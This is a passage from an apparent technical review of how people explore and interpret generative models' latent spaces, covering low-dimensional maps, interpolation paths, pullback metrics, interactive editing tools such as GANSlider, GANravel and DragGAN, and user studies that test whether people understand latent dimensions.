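Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They instead tested how well a classifier could predict a point's cell type from its neighbours on the plot. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. Yet t-SNE and UMAP preserved fewer than four in ten of the exact nearest neighbours. Because the cell types came from clustering, which might favour such plots, they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

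Both papers reject reading distances off the plot or using it for further calculations. They disagree on whether the plot helps to generate ideas, and the class results support Lause and colleagues on that point. It is reasonable to treat a group on a map of latent codes as a hypothesis and test it by decoding the group's members and comparing distances in the full latent space.

Maps show gradual change less well. De Bodt and colleagues note that a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one ancestry cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a code halfway between two kinds of image could appear to belong to one of them. Random variation can also add false patterns. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), one UMAP plot of nerve-fibre data showed points of one class in the middle of another, but a second run with the same settings did not.

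The choice of codes to plot also matters. Two random codes from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian are nearly always between 29 and 35 units apart, so a GAN's input codes are nearly equidistant, and small changes can produce very different maps. *PolyGandr* avoids this by mapping activations from an intermediate layer. Li and colleagues use a version of UMAP that trains a network to do the projection, so they can add new samples without redrawing the map.

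Ross and colleagues point out that t-SNE and UMAP plots do not show what individual latent dimensions mean. The axes of these plots have no meaning of their own, because rotating a plot leaves its quality unchanged.

### Interpolating between two codes

An interpolation is a series of outputs decoded from points along a path between two latent codes. It shows whether a model can produce plausible intermediate outputs or only the examples at the ends. The obvious path is a straight line, $z_u=(1-u)z_0+u z_1$, with $u$ rising from 0 to 1.

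In a high-dimensional Gaussian latent space, the straight line between two independently drawn codes passes through a region that the model almost never samples. A code's squared length is the sum of its squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so a 512-dimensional code has a typical length of $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Each coordinate of the midpoint is the average of two independent numbers with variance 1, so its variance is one half. The midpoint's typical length is therefore $\sqrt{256}=16$, more than nine standard deviations below that of a code.

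Spherical interpolation corrects the length by following an arc:

$$z_u=\frac{\sin((1-u)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_0+\frac{\sin(u\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two codes, which is close to 90 degrees when they are independent. At the midpoint both weights are then 0.71, and the length is again 22.6. The arc suits a GAN's input space or a diffusion model's starting noise. StyleGAN's intermediate space $\mathcal{W}$ has no fixed distribution, so there is no set length to maintain, and people normally use straight lines there.

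### The pullback metric

Both kinds of path ignore what the decoder does. Equal steps in latent space can change the output by very different amounts, and the pullback metric measures how much. It starts from the decoder's Jacobian $J(z)$, the matrix whose columns are the changes $J_i$. A small step $dz$ changes the output by $J\,dz$, and the squared size of that change is

$$\|J\,dz\|^2=dz^{\top}G(z)\,dz,\qquad G(z)=J(z)^{\top}J(z)$$

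The matrix $G$ is called the pullback metric because it pulls distances between outputs back to the latent space. Its off-diagonal entries are zero when the latent dimensions change the output in perpendicular directions, which Galperin and Köthe's penalty encourages.

Adding up the small changes along a path gives its length. If $v$ is the path's velocity at time $t$ and $G$ is the metric at the point reached by then, the length is

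$$\int_0^1\sqrt{v^{\top}G\,v}\;dt$$

A shortest path, or geodesic, connects two outputs with the least total change along the way, and it may be curved in latent space.

A globe is a familiar two-dimensional example. Let the code consist of a latitude $\phi$ and a longitude, both in radians, and let the decoder turn it into a point on a sphere of radius 1. A step in latitude moves the point by the same distance everywhere, whereas lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles. The metric is therefore

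$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\cos^2\phi\end{pmatrix}$$

At 60 degrees north, a step of 0.1 in longitude moves the point by only 0.05 on the globe. If two points at this latitude are 90 degrees of longitude apart, the straight line between them in latent space keeps the latitude constant and has a length of 0.785 on the globe. The shortest path on the globe, like the route of a long-haul flight, bends north to about 68 degrees and has a length of 0.723.

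The shortest path usually has no formula for a real decoder. *Curveball Steering* (2026) approximates the path by placing a series of points between its two ends and adjusting them to minimise the path's energy, which is the length integral without the square root. It also averages the metric over several trained decoders to allow for uncertainty.

Calculating the pullback metric takes a lot of computation and memory. For a decoder with 512 latent dimensions and a 256 by 256 colour image, the Jacobian has about 100 million entries, and it changes from point to point. In *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026), the full pullback metrics for VAEs did not fit in the available memory, so the experiments used an approximation that needed less.

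A more basic problem is the choice of distance between outputs, which limits how natural a geodesic can look. Under pixel distance, a slight shift in a striped shirt counts as a large change and a new expression as a small one. Using a classifier's features instead can help, but *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that the metric then inherits the classifier's weaknesses. Tiny, meaningless changes can fool an ordinary classifier, so a path that is short under this metric may pass through images that look wrong to people.

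### Geometry in diffusion models

A diffusion model's noisy images are as large as its outputs, so it has no compact latent space on which to define the metric. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, use the score function instead. The score is the gradient of the log probability density at a noisy image, which the denoising network already estimates. Their metric is $J^{\top}J$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the score.

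For example, suppose the data are Gaussian and lie near a horizontal line, with a variance of 100 along the line and 1 across it. The score at the point $(x, y)$ is then $(-x/100,\,-y)$. A unit step along the line changes the score by 0.01, and a unit step away from it changes the score by 1. The metric therefore treats a step away from the line as 100 times as long as an equal step along it, so the shortest paths stay close to the data or run parallel to them.

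Saito and Matsubara first tested this on two-dimensional points arranged in a C shape, where a straight path between the arms crosses the empty middle. They measured how much the probability density varied along 50 paths of each type. The standard deviation was 0.161 for straight paths, 0.083 for spherical paths and 0.070 for their own. It was 0.107 for paths chosen to pass through high density, because these move towards the dense centre of the band and then back out.

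They then interpolated between pairs of images with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their method adds noise to both images, starts from the spherical path and adjusts the points in between for 500 steps, so that the score changes as little as possible along the way. It then removes the noise from each point. For video, they took the first and third of three consecutive frames and compared the interpolated image with the real second frame. Lower is better in every column:

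| Path | Fréchet distance, animal faces | Fréchet distance, CelebA-HQ | Squared pixel error, video (× 1,000) | Perceptual error, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 119.6 | 95.7 | 12.1 | 0.590 |
| Spherical | 26.1 | 37.8 | 15.4 | 0.487 |
| Towards high density | 25.8 | 36.0 | 13.3 | 0.334 |
| Score-based metric | 21.0 | 32.5 | 8.8 | 0.318 |

The spherical path gives much better images than the straight one, as expected from the lengths of the codes. Its pixel error on this video set is nevertheless higher, probably because straight paths give blurry images, and blur keeps pixel-by-pixel error low. Paths towards high density produce over-smoothed images with little texture.

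The video results are the strongest evidence for the score-based metric because they can be compared with a real frame. The Fréchet distances were calculated from only 200 reference images per dataset. All the face pairs were fairly similar, so the test provides little evidence about paths between very different images.

*Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) instead measures change in the activations at and before the denoising network's bottleneck. Two noisy images are close if their activations are similar, even if their pixels differ. This works as a true distance only if every small change to the noisy image also changes those activations. A change that leaves them the same has length zero, so a "shortest" path can include any amount of it without getting longer.

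## Interactive tools for exploring latent spaces

Interactive tools generate new outputs while the user works, whereas traversals, maps and interpolations show outputs that someone chose in advance. If a latent direction for glasses also seems to change age, for example, the user can immediately try it on another face. Most studies of these tools don't measure whether people come to understand the model this way.

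### Three parts of a tool

*A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* divides each tool into the control the user handles, what changes inside the model, and the function that connects them. Tools with the same kind of control can differ in the other two parts. For example, a slider in GANSlider changes a latent code, while a slider in *SliderSpace* (2025) scales a low-rank change to the model's weights.

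A tool can also let users change a model's internals indirectly. In Prompt-to-Prompt, the user edits a text prompt, and the tool then adjusts the attention maps, internal grids that link each word to places in the image. It uses the original prompt's maps for the early denoising steps and the new prompt's maps for the rest, which keeps the image's layout.

Most of the 51 systems in the survey rely on text prompts and image-based conditions such as masks. Most mappings are fixed and one-to-one, so a control always performs the same operation, whatever the current image.

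The survey started from 21 systems that its authors already knew, so it does not measure how common each design is in practice. It also left out tools that analyse a model without changing what it generates, so its findings apply to tools for controlling output, which people may or may not use to study a model.

### Sliders and previews

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) compared plain sliders with sliders that display a strip of five preview images. Each slider moved the latent code of a StyleGAN2 face along one principal component from GANSpace. The previews showed how a slider would change the current face, so moving one slider updated the previews on all of them.

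The 138 online participants each did 14 tasks, seven with plain sliders and seven with previews. The number of sliders rose from 1 to 10. In each task, the participant adjusted one face to match another. The program had made the target face by moving the same sliders to random positions, so a perfect match was always possible.

Each additional slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19 per cent and added about 23 seconds to a task. At that rate, ten plain sliders would take nearly five times as many actions as one. With previews, the number of actions levelled off at three or four sliders. Previews also made participants less likely to overshoot the right position or work through the sliders from top to bottom.

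Yet previews made no significant difference to speed or final accuracy. Looking at up to 50 small pictures takes time, and the previews took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders.

The tasks differed in more than the number of sliders. Each task used the highest-ranked components, so extra sliders controlled components with less variance, whose effects may be harder to see. The tasks with the most sliders also came last in each set, when participants had more practice but may have been more tired.

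Previews did not significantly improve ratings of how interpretable the sliders were. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35 per cent asked for labels. Dang and colleagues conclude that previews mainly taught people how to use the sliders, but did not necessarily enable them to explain what each one controlled.

### Why equal steps look unequal

A slider that moves through latent space in equal steps can change the image by very different amounts from one step to the next. *UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) describes three faults that users notice: dead zones, where the image barely changes; jumps, where it changes abruptly; and reversals, where moving the slider forward partly undoes the edit.

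Suppose an edit produces the following shares of its total visible change as its internal strength rises:

| Strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the visible change | 0% | 2% | 10% | 85% | 100% |

If the slider sets the strength directly, the first half of its range produces only a tenth of the change, and the next quarter produces three quarters of it. One remedy is to set the strength at each slider position according to how much change it produces. The slider's midpoint would then apply a strength of about 0.63, which produces half of the change if the change increases steadily between strengths of 0.50 and 0.75.

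Remapping cannot repair a reversal. If a face gets older, then younger and then older again as the strength rises, a slider that passes through all these strengths will show the same reversal, only at a different speed. UniSlider therefore trains a low-rank weight change to make the visible distance from the original image grow in proportion to the strength:

$$D(x_0,x_s)=s\,D(x_0,x_1)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $x_1$ the full edit and $x_s$ the image at strength $s$. The distance $D$ comes from DreamSim, a network trained on human judgements of similarity. The loss also requires the distance to the full edit to shrink at the same rate, which penalises reversals. After training, the tool remaps the strength to reduce the remaining unevenness.

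Serrano-Lozano and colleagues tested both steps on 300 edits. They measured unevenness as the spread of the visible step sizes relative to their mean. Remapping reduced the unevenness of an earlier method, SliderEdit, from 1.20 to 0.87, but a measure of backward steps rose by about a third. UniSlider with remapping reached 0.65, so its steps still vary considerably. In a study with 25 observers, it won about four fifths of the comparisons with other sliders, both overall and for evenness.

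In *FreeSliders*, Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in sliders for diffusion models and extended the test from images to video and audio. Their procedure estimates where a property saturates, such as the strength beyond which a face stops looking older, and then rescales the range up to that point.

When each step of a slider changes the output by the same amount, users can predict how much the output will change, but not what will change. For example, a slider for age could move in even steps and still add glasses.

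### Directions that users find and correct

Sliders usually come with directions that an algorithm or developer has chosen. Evirgen and Chen (2022), in *GANzilla*, let users search for their own among StyleGAN2's style channels:

1. The user can brush over a region, such as the mouth, to limit the search to channels that are active there.
2. The program generates many random directions, applies each to a face and groups the resulting pictures into clusters. It shows one picture from each cluster.
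3. The user selects promising clusters. The program averages random pairs of directions from them, adds some random variation and forms new clusters.
4. The user tries a direction on other faces, with a slider for its strength, and either saves it or continues searching.

The program clusters pictures because the directions themselves are hard to compare. Equal changes to two style channels can have very different visible effects.

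Twelve people from a university tested the tool. In one set of tasks, they had to find a direction that reproduced a given edit. In 33 of 36 tasks, their result was among the five closest to the target when ranked with 1,000 random directions. This is a weak test, because the random directions were not chosen to match any target. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the edited faces averaged between 0.42 and 0.54, and the unedited ones between 0.25 and 0.39.

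Participants rated testing a direction on other faces as the tool's most useful feature. Many also ran a direction backwards to check what it did. Some noticed unwanted changes, such as a different skin tone when they made a face happier.

*GANravel* (Evirgen and Chen, 2023) gives users two ways to correct directions that also change an unintended attribute. One is to change the weights of the example images, which balances the two groups without adding new ones. If two of three faces with glasses are old but only one of two faces without glasses is old, doubling the weight of the young face with glasses makes each group half old, so the direction no longer adds age.

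For local changes, the user can instead paint a mask. If adding glasses also closes the mouth, the user paints over the mouth, and the program reduces the direction's effect on channels that are active there. This is approximate, because a channel can be active in a region without controlling what appears in it.

In a study with 16 participants, the final directions made with GANravel for glasses, smiling and age changed fewer unrelated attributes than those of four other methods. After an edit, a classifier that detects 40 attributes no longer detected 3.4 per cent of them and detected 4.6 per cent that it had not found before. For InterFaceGAN, the best of the other methods, the figures were 6.3 and 8.8 per cent. GANravel's users spent about nine minutes on each direction and could check the results as they went, whereas InterFaceGAN finds its directions automatically.

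Another 16 people edited images of dogs to make memes. A breed-recognition network was used to measure how similar the edited dogs were to the originals. The average similarity was 0.91 with GANravel, 0.45 with GANzilla, and 0.90 when participants used GANravel to correct directions from GANzilla. This score is higher when an edit preserves the breed, but it does not measure whether the edit made the intended change.

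### Dragging points in the image

Sliders are awkward for spatial edits, such as moving a nose to a particular place. *Drag Your GAN* (Pan, Tewari and colleagues, 2023) introduces DragGAN, a tool that lets users click on a point in a generated image and on the place where it should go. DragGAN then searches for a latent code that produces the change.

The search repeats two steps. To move a point $p$, the program adjusts the code to reduce

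$$\sum_{q\text{ near }p}\|F(q)-F(q+d)\|_1$$

where $F$ contains the activations of a middle layer of StyleGAN2 and $d$ is a step of one pixel towards the target. The calculation treats $F(q)$ as fixed. The code therefore changes so that the activations one step closer to the target become more like those currently around the point, and that part of the image shifts slightly.

The program then finds where the point went by searching a small area for the activations that best match those at the original point. Without this step, it would soon start dragging something else, such as the background. An edit usually takes 30 to 200 repetitions and a few seconds. To preserve colours and textures, the program changes only the codes for the first six layers, which mainly control shape and position.

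DragGAN finds a new path through latent space for every drag instead of following the usual one-to-one pattern. Pan and colleagues tested its precision without human participants, using 1,000 pairs of random faces. They moved facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, from their positions in one face to those in the other. With a single landmark, DragGAN reduced the average distance from the target from 12.9 to 2.4, whereas an earlier dragging tool only reduced it to 11.6. With 68 landmarks at once, DragGAN reduced it from 16.0 to 4.7.

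Dragging can give hints about what a model has learned. For example, opening a lion's mouth revealed teeth, and dragging a dog's head moved its whole body unless the user marked the head as the only movable area. But many latent codes can put a point in the requested place, and the search finds only one. The user also doesn't see which latent dimensions changed. Pan and colleagues found that human poses unlike those in the training data could produce visible faults.

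### Maps with local controls

GANSlider uses the same principal components throughout the latent space. If the codes lie on a curved surface, components that suit one region may suit another poorly. For example, describing a full circle of codes takes two components, but one is nearly enough for a short arc.

Li and colleagues designed LatentGandr to use this local structure. The program prepares the latent space in three stages:

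1. It estimates how many dimensions the codes really occupy. To do this, it draws balls of increasing radius around sample codes and measures how far the codes inside spread in each direction. Along a real dimension, the spread grows in proportion to the radius. Spread caused by curvature grows with the square of the radius, and spread caused by noise stays about the same.
2. It covers the space with neighbourhoods by placing balls on randomly chosen codes until every sample lies in at least one ball.
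3. It runs PCA separately on the codes in each neighbourhood.

A circle of radius 10 shows how curvature differs from a real dimension. Codes 1 unit along the tangent from a chosen point lie about 0.05 off the tangent. At 2 units, they lie about 0.2 off, so doubling the distance quadruples the deviation.

The user picks a neighbourhood from a map of thumbnails and then explores image grids, each varying two local components. For a StyleGAN2 model of wild animals, six local components fitted the codes better than eight global ones, as measured by the distances between the codes and their projections. The comparison favours the local method because it fits a new set of components for each neighbourhood.

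Fifteen university students used both LatentGandr and GANSlider to recreate six images of wild animals. LatentGandr was about as accurate as GANSlider but required more actions and more time. Participants found it easier to get started with LatentGandr but preferred GANSlider for fine adjustments. With both tools, they found it somewhat unclear which visual features each control changed.

The paper's conclusion that LatentGandr outperforms methods like GANSlider therefore rests on the geometric tests, not on the user results. Li and colleagues also point to cases in which LatentGandr's images looked closer to the target despite a larger measured distance, but these are selected examples. Both tools used eight components, so the study did not test whether people could manage with six. The tools differed in both their components and their displays, so the study cannot separate the effects of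 the two.

PolyGandr, a later tool by Li and colleagues, lets users build latent directions from examples on a map. The user places one marker on a starting image and two more on contrasting groups, such as older and younger faces. The difference between the groups' average latent codes gives the direction, and the user sets the step size with a slider. The map shows the resulting path.

A marker can also lie between existing samples. One option is to weight each nearby code $z_i$ by the inverse of its distance $d_i$ from the marker on the map:

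$$z=\sum_i w_i z_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/d_i}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

Samples at distances 1, 2 and 4 have weights of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. In a second view, the user can change the mixture by moving samples closer or further away. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with an age direction that made a woman look male at its far end. Adjusting the mixture of younger faces removed most of the unwanted change.

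For StyleGAN2, the UMAP plot shows intermediate activations, but the edits are in the 512-dimensional style space, so a straight path between two codes can look curved on the plot. With Stable Diffusion XL, averaging codes gives blurry images, so the program adds noise to the average and denoises it again. Some of the detail in the result comes from this denoising rather than from the selected examples.

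The only user study of PolyGandr was a 40-minute session with one engineer, an expert in rotational kirigami. This technique involves cutting flat sheets so that parts rise and rotate to form a three-dimensional structure. The map showed 20,000 four-sided shapes, and a geometric program calculated the cuts for each. The map helped the engineer try very different shapes quickly, but the engineer preferred to move the corners directly for fine adjustments. This application had no learned generative model, so the session cannot show whether PolyGandr helps people understand one.

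### What the user studies measure

The studies differ widely in size and purpose:

| Tool | Participants | Material | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSlider | 138 | Faces | Actions, time, accuracy, ratings |
| GANzilla | 12 | Faces | Match to the goal, ratings |
| GANravel | 16 and 16 | Faces and dogs | Unwanted changes, ratings |
| DragGAN | None | Faces, animals and cars | Precision, image quality, time |
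| LatentGandr | 15 | Wild animals | Actions, time, accuracy, comments |
| PolyGandr | 1 | Kirigami shapes | Comments |

These measures show whether people can steer a model, which they can do without understanding it. In a matching task, a person can move each slider in turn and leave it where the picture looks closest to the target. This works even if the person cannot say what any slider does, as long as the sliders affect the image fairly independently.

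User satisfaction is even weaker evidence of success. Every participant in the GANravel studies rated their success at finding the intended directions as 6 or 7 out of 7. But in the face study, a classifier found the requested attribute in only 75 per cent of edited images for glasses, smiling and age, and in 64 per cent for lipstick, eye size and curly hair. Classifier errors and weak edit settings may explain some of these failures, but the ratings alone do not reveal them.

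GANravel offers some evidence that users learn with practice. After three tasks, participants' initial directions were 41 per cent more disentangled than before. Several said they had started choosing examples of different ages and genders in advance because they had learned which properties the model tended to change together. The study did not test this knowledge separately from their skill with the tool.

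It is also unclear how far the results apply to other models and users. Apart from GANSlider's online sample, nearly all participants in these six projects came from universities. The studies with more than one participant all used GANs trained on a single kind of image, either faces or animals. The user studies did not cover text prompts, which were among the main controls in the survey of 51 systems, or low-rank weight changes, which were among the parts most often exposed.

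## Testing whether people understand a latent space

A matching task can measure understanding as well as control if researchers keep the interface the same and change the model, because people should do better with a model whose latent dimensions they understand. Ross and colleagues based their interactive reconstruction test on this idea. Unlike a disentanglement score, it needs no ground-truth factors, so it also works on real data.

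### The reconstruction task

For each question, the program draws two codes at random and decodes both. One output is the target. The user changes the other with a slider for each continuous latent dimension and a set of unlabelled buttons for any categorical one. The output updates as the user works, and the screen shows its percentage agreement with the target. The question ends when agreement reaches a threshold. Users may skip a question after actively trying for 30 seconds (45 for handwritten digits).

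Agreement is 1 minus a distance. For dSprites, the distance is

$$d(x,x')=\frac{\sum_i|x_i-x'_i|}{\sum_i\big(|x_i|+|x'_i|\big)}$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ in the two images. Black background pixels are 0 in both images and don't count. If two shapes of 100 pixels each overlap in 90 pixels, the distance is 20/200, or 0.1, which is just close enough. For the curves of Sinelines, the distance is the share of the 64 points at which the curves differ by more than 0.5, and the threshold is again 0.1. For MNIST digits, agreement is the intersection over union of the white areas, and 75 per cent is enough.

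A person who knows that one slider controls size can see that the target is larger, pick that slider and move it the right way, while someone who doesn't know has to experiment. Ross and colleagues therefore expected understanding to make people faster and more successful. They also expected people to learn what the dimensions mean through practice, as long as the dimensions are meaningful.

The design draws on research about learning. All the dimensions are available together because some make sense only in combination, such as a wave's frequency and amplitude. Feedback is immediate. The sliders are both the explanation and the test, so people cannot ignore the explanation and guess.

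The main measure is the completion rate, the share of questions that people solve. The program also records the time taken, how far people move the sliders, and the squared difference between output and target summed over the time spent on a question. This total is low if someone gets close to the target quickly. After working with each model, people rate the difficulty from 1 to 7.

### Guessing one dimension

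As a baseline, Ross and colleagues used a task closer to existing tests of interpretability. The user sees an output and guesses whether one latent dimension is low, medium or high, so random guessing is right a third of the time. The screen also shows either traversals of that dimension, in five rows of seven outputs, or exemplars, with eight generated outputs for each level. The program gives the correct answer after each guess.

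To find out which task measures understanding, they needed models that clearly differ in interpretability. For dSprites and Sinelines, they compared three models with five latent dimensions each. The ground-truth model uses the true factors as its code. The autoencoder learns only to reconstruct its input, without the KL term of a VAE, and its code is heavily entangled. The third is an ordinary VAE. A good test should at least separate the ground-truth model from the autoencoder.

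They ran four studies, two of them with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks:

| Study | People | What each person did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, thinking aloud | 3 | Tried two combinations of dataset and task |
| Online, known factors | 90 | One dataset and one task, with all three models |
| Digits, thinking aloud | 10 | Reconstruction with three models |
| Digits, online | 105 | Reconstruction with one of seven models |

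In the think-aloud sessions, students recruited through computer science mailing lists described their strategies as they worked. The online studies had 15 participants in each condition.

### Results with known factors

These are the average results of the reconstruction task, next to the models' disentanglement scores:

| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Completion rate | Difficulty | Accumulated error (thousands) |
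|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 55.8 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.2 | 60.1 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 23.6 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.9 | 163.5 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.1 | 59.6 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 52.0 |

On both datasets, completion rates rank the models in the same order as DCI and MIG, but the relative sizes of the differences don't match. The VAE closes about 60 per cent of the gap in completion rate between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model, but only 24 to 30 per cent of the gap in DCI and 6 to 12 per cent of the gap in MIG. Two codes with a MIG near zero can therefore differ greatly in how usable they are.

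The two VAEs have the same DCI score but were not equally easy to use. People rated the VAE almost as easy as the ground-truth model on Sinelines, but nearly as hard as the autoencoder on dSprites. In the pilot, one participant quickly found separate sliders for the slope and height of the line on Sinelines. Another found that two sliders on dSprites moved the shape diagonally, which mixes horizontal and vertical position. DCI summarises how much mixing there is, but these comments suggest that some mixtures are harder to work with than others.

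### Why the guessing task failed

The guessing task did not clearly separate the models. These are the shares of correct guesses:

| Dataset and display | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, exemplars | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| dSprites, traversals | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Sinelines, exemplars | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

On Sinelines, people guessed best with the entangled autoencoder. They also rated it the easiest of the three models, with either display.

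People could make these guesses without understanding the model. One pilot participant first formed hypotheses about what each dimension meant but found them irrelevant to the decisions. Another looked for the example that most resembled the output. This worked especially well for the Sinelines autoencoder, because its high and low examples had little variety and were easy to match.

The ground-truth models had some dimensions that are simple to explain but hard to guess from still pictures. Rotation is the clearest case. The low examples came from the 1st to 5th percentile of each dimension and the high ones from the 95th to 99th. For rotation, these ranges are roughly 4 to 18 degrees and 342 to 356 degrees, so a low and a high example can be only about 7 degrees apart. The medium examples are about half a turn away, which makes no visible difference to a square or an ellipse, two of the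 three dSprites shapes. Nearly all guesses about shape and size were right, but guesses about rotation, and about the phase of the wave in Sinelines, were right about a third of the time, no better than chance.

Reconstruction avoids this problem. If both ends of the rotation slider produce the same picture, the user can match the target with either one.

### Traversals against exemplars

The guessing task also compared exemplars with traversals. On dSprites, accuracy was higher with exemplars for all three models, most clearly for the ground-truth model (0.75 against 0.60). Traversal users did worse even though the practice questions had screened them more heavily, removing 29 per cent of them compared with 9 per cent of exemplar users. They nevertheless gave lower difficulty ratings for five of the six models, so people may think traversals are easier than they are.

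The layout of a traversal can hide the change it is supposed to show. When the images run in a row from left to right, a shape's horizontal movement within the frame is mixed with the shift from one frame to the next across the page. People struggled with horizontal position in this display but were almost perfect on vertical position. With exemplars, accuracy for both positions fell between these two levels. Ross and colleagues suggest showing spatial changes over time instead, as a slider does.

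One participant who tried both displays preferred exemplars because they were already sorted into low, medium and high. With traversals, the participant had to imagine the boundaries. The task asked for those same categories, so exemplars may have less of an advantage when someone wants to know what a dimension does.

### Results with handwritten digits

MNIST has no complete set of ground-truth factors, so Ross and colleagues could not calculate DCI or MIG. They compared reconstruction results for seven models. The semi-supervised model was a β-TCVAE (a VAE with an extra penalty on total correlation) that also received each digit's label during training. People using it could choose the digit with a button and adjust its style with the sliders.

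| Model | Continuous dimensions | Completion rate | Difficulty | Accumulated error (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 5 in total | 0.51 | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Semi-supervised | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 47.8 |
| Semi-supervised | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

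The think-aloud sessions were consistent with these results. All ten students found the semi-supervised model easier to understand than the autoencoder. The five who used the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model all independently labelled the same slider "thick" or "thickness". For the five-dimensional β-TCVAE, some labels were strings of digits such as "3-5-6", which suggests that the slider changed the digit as well as its style. On average, only a fifth of the students could label a given dimension of the autoencoder.

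Much of the semi-supervised model's advantage may come from the digit buttons, which every student mentioned. Students understood its other dimensions less completely. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement that they understood many of the dimensions at an average of 3.6 with five sliders and 2.4 with ten. The online completion rate was almost the same for both versions, so people can keep solving the task while feeling that they understand less.

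### How strong the statistical evidence is

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests. If no real differences existed, about 22 of them would still produce p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The researchers therefore divided 0.05 by 435 and required a p-value below 0.00011. The difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model met this threshold on both synthetic datasets.

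On MNIST, the difference between the five-dimensional autoencoder and the semi-supervised model meets the threshold for accumulated error but not for completion rate (0.0006) or difficulty (0.001). The result is still convincing, because the threshold is stricter than this comparison needs. Ross and colleagues had predicted which model would do better, and that model did better on all three measures.

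The evidence is weaker for methods that use no labels. The β-TCVAE's completion rate differs from the autoencoder's with a p-value of about 0.015 and from the VAE's with a p-value of about 0.05, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Its average accumulated error is no lower than the autoencoder's, but a few extreme results account for this, and its median is lower. Ross and colleagues conclude that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. For training without labels, the evidence for that conclusion is a modest difference between groups of 15 people.

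### Solving the task without understanding

People can succeed by trial and error, as in other matching tasks. Several students moved one slider at a time and watched the agreement figure until it stopped rising. One said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it.

This strategy can work better with a disentangled code. Suppose the total squared error is 9 times the squared error in position plus the squared error in size. If each slider controls one factor, a user can solve the task in one pass by moving each to its best setting. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the best setting of each slider depends on where the other is set. A user who starts with the right position and a size that is off by 1 then needs six moves to reduce the total squared error from 1 to 0.10. The disentangled model would therefore have a higher completion rate even if nobody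 learned what its sliders did.

Ross and colleagues consider a related objection, that some models are easier because they produce fewer different images, which leaves less to search. They use reconstruction error as a rough guide to this variety, since a model that reproduces images more accurately can presumably make a wider range of them. The autoencoder has the lowest error of the five-dimensional MNIST models, which fits the objection. But the semi-supervised model has a lower error than the β-TCVAE (20.8 against 25.4) and a higher completion rate. On Sinelines, the ground-truth model can reproduce every curve exactly and still has the highest completion rate. The size of the search space alone therefore cannot explain the results, though a disentangled space might still be easier to search blindly.

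The best evidence of understanding comes from what people said and how their performance changed. Students gave matching labels to the same sliders, and with models they understood, they could often choose the right slider and direction in advance. In the online studies, performance improved most consistently from earlier to later questions for the ground-truth and semi-supervised models. With the autoencoder, it sometimes got worse, perhaps because people gave up. Completion rate alone probably reflects both understanding and ease of search.

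Dang and colleagues left the agreement figure out of their GANSlider study because it makes blind search easier. Their participants still tended to work through plain sliders in order, so removing the figure does not force people to form an idea of what each slider does.

### Exclusions, distances and the number of sliders

For the online MNIST study, Ross and colleagues kept only people who solved at least one of the seven questions, partly because some of the others had never noticed the buttons. This rule removed far more people from the hard models. With ten dimensions, 42 per cent of the autoencoder's users remained, compared with 88 per cent of the semi-supervised model's. Counting the excluded people as having solved nothing would lower the completion rate from 0.35 to about 0.15 for the autoencoder and from 0.71 to about 0.63 for the semi-supervised model. The exclusions probably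 made the gap between these models look smaller than it was.

The choice of distance measure also affects the results. Eight of the ten students said that the agreement figure did not match how similar the digits looked. If a vertical stroke three pixels wide shifts sideways by one pixel, the old and new strokes share two columns out of four, so their agreement is 50 per cent. This is well below the target of 75, although the digit looks almost the same. Li and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with LatentGandr. Ross and colleagues suggest using distances that model human perception, if a browser can calculate them fast enough.

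None of the models had more than ten continuous dimensions. With each extra slider in Dang and colleagues' study, the odds of a higher interpretability rating for the sliders fell by about a third, even though the underlying model stayed the same. Results for models of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. For models with a hundred dimensions, Ross and colleagues propose letting people group or label the sliders, or testing a few dimensions at a time. They suspect that such a model may be impossible to understand as a whole unless only a few dimensions matter at once.

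### Later studies with people

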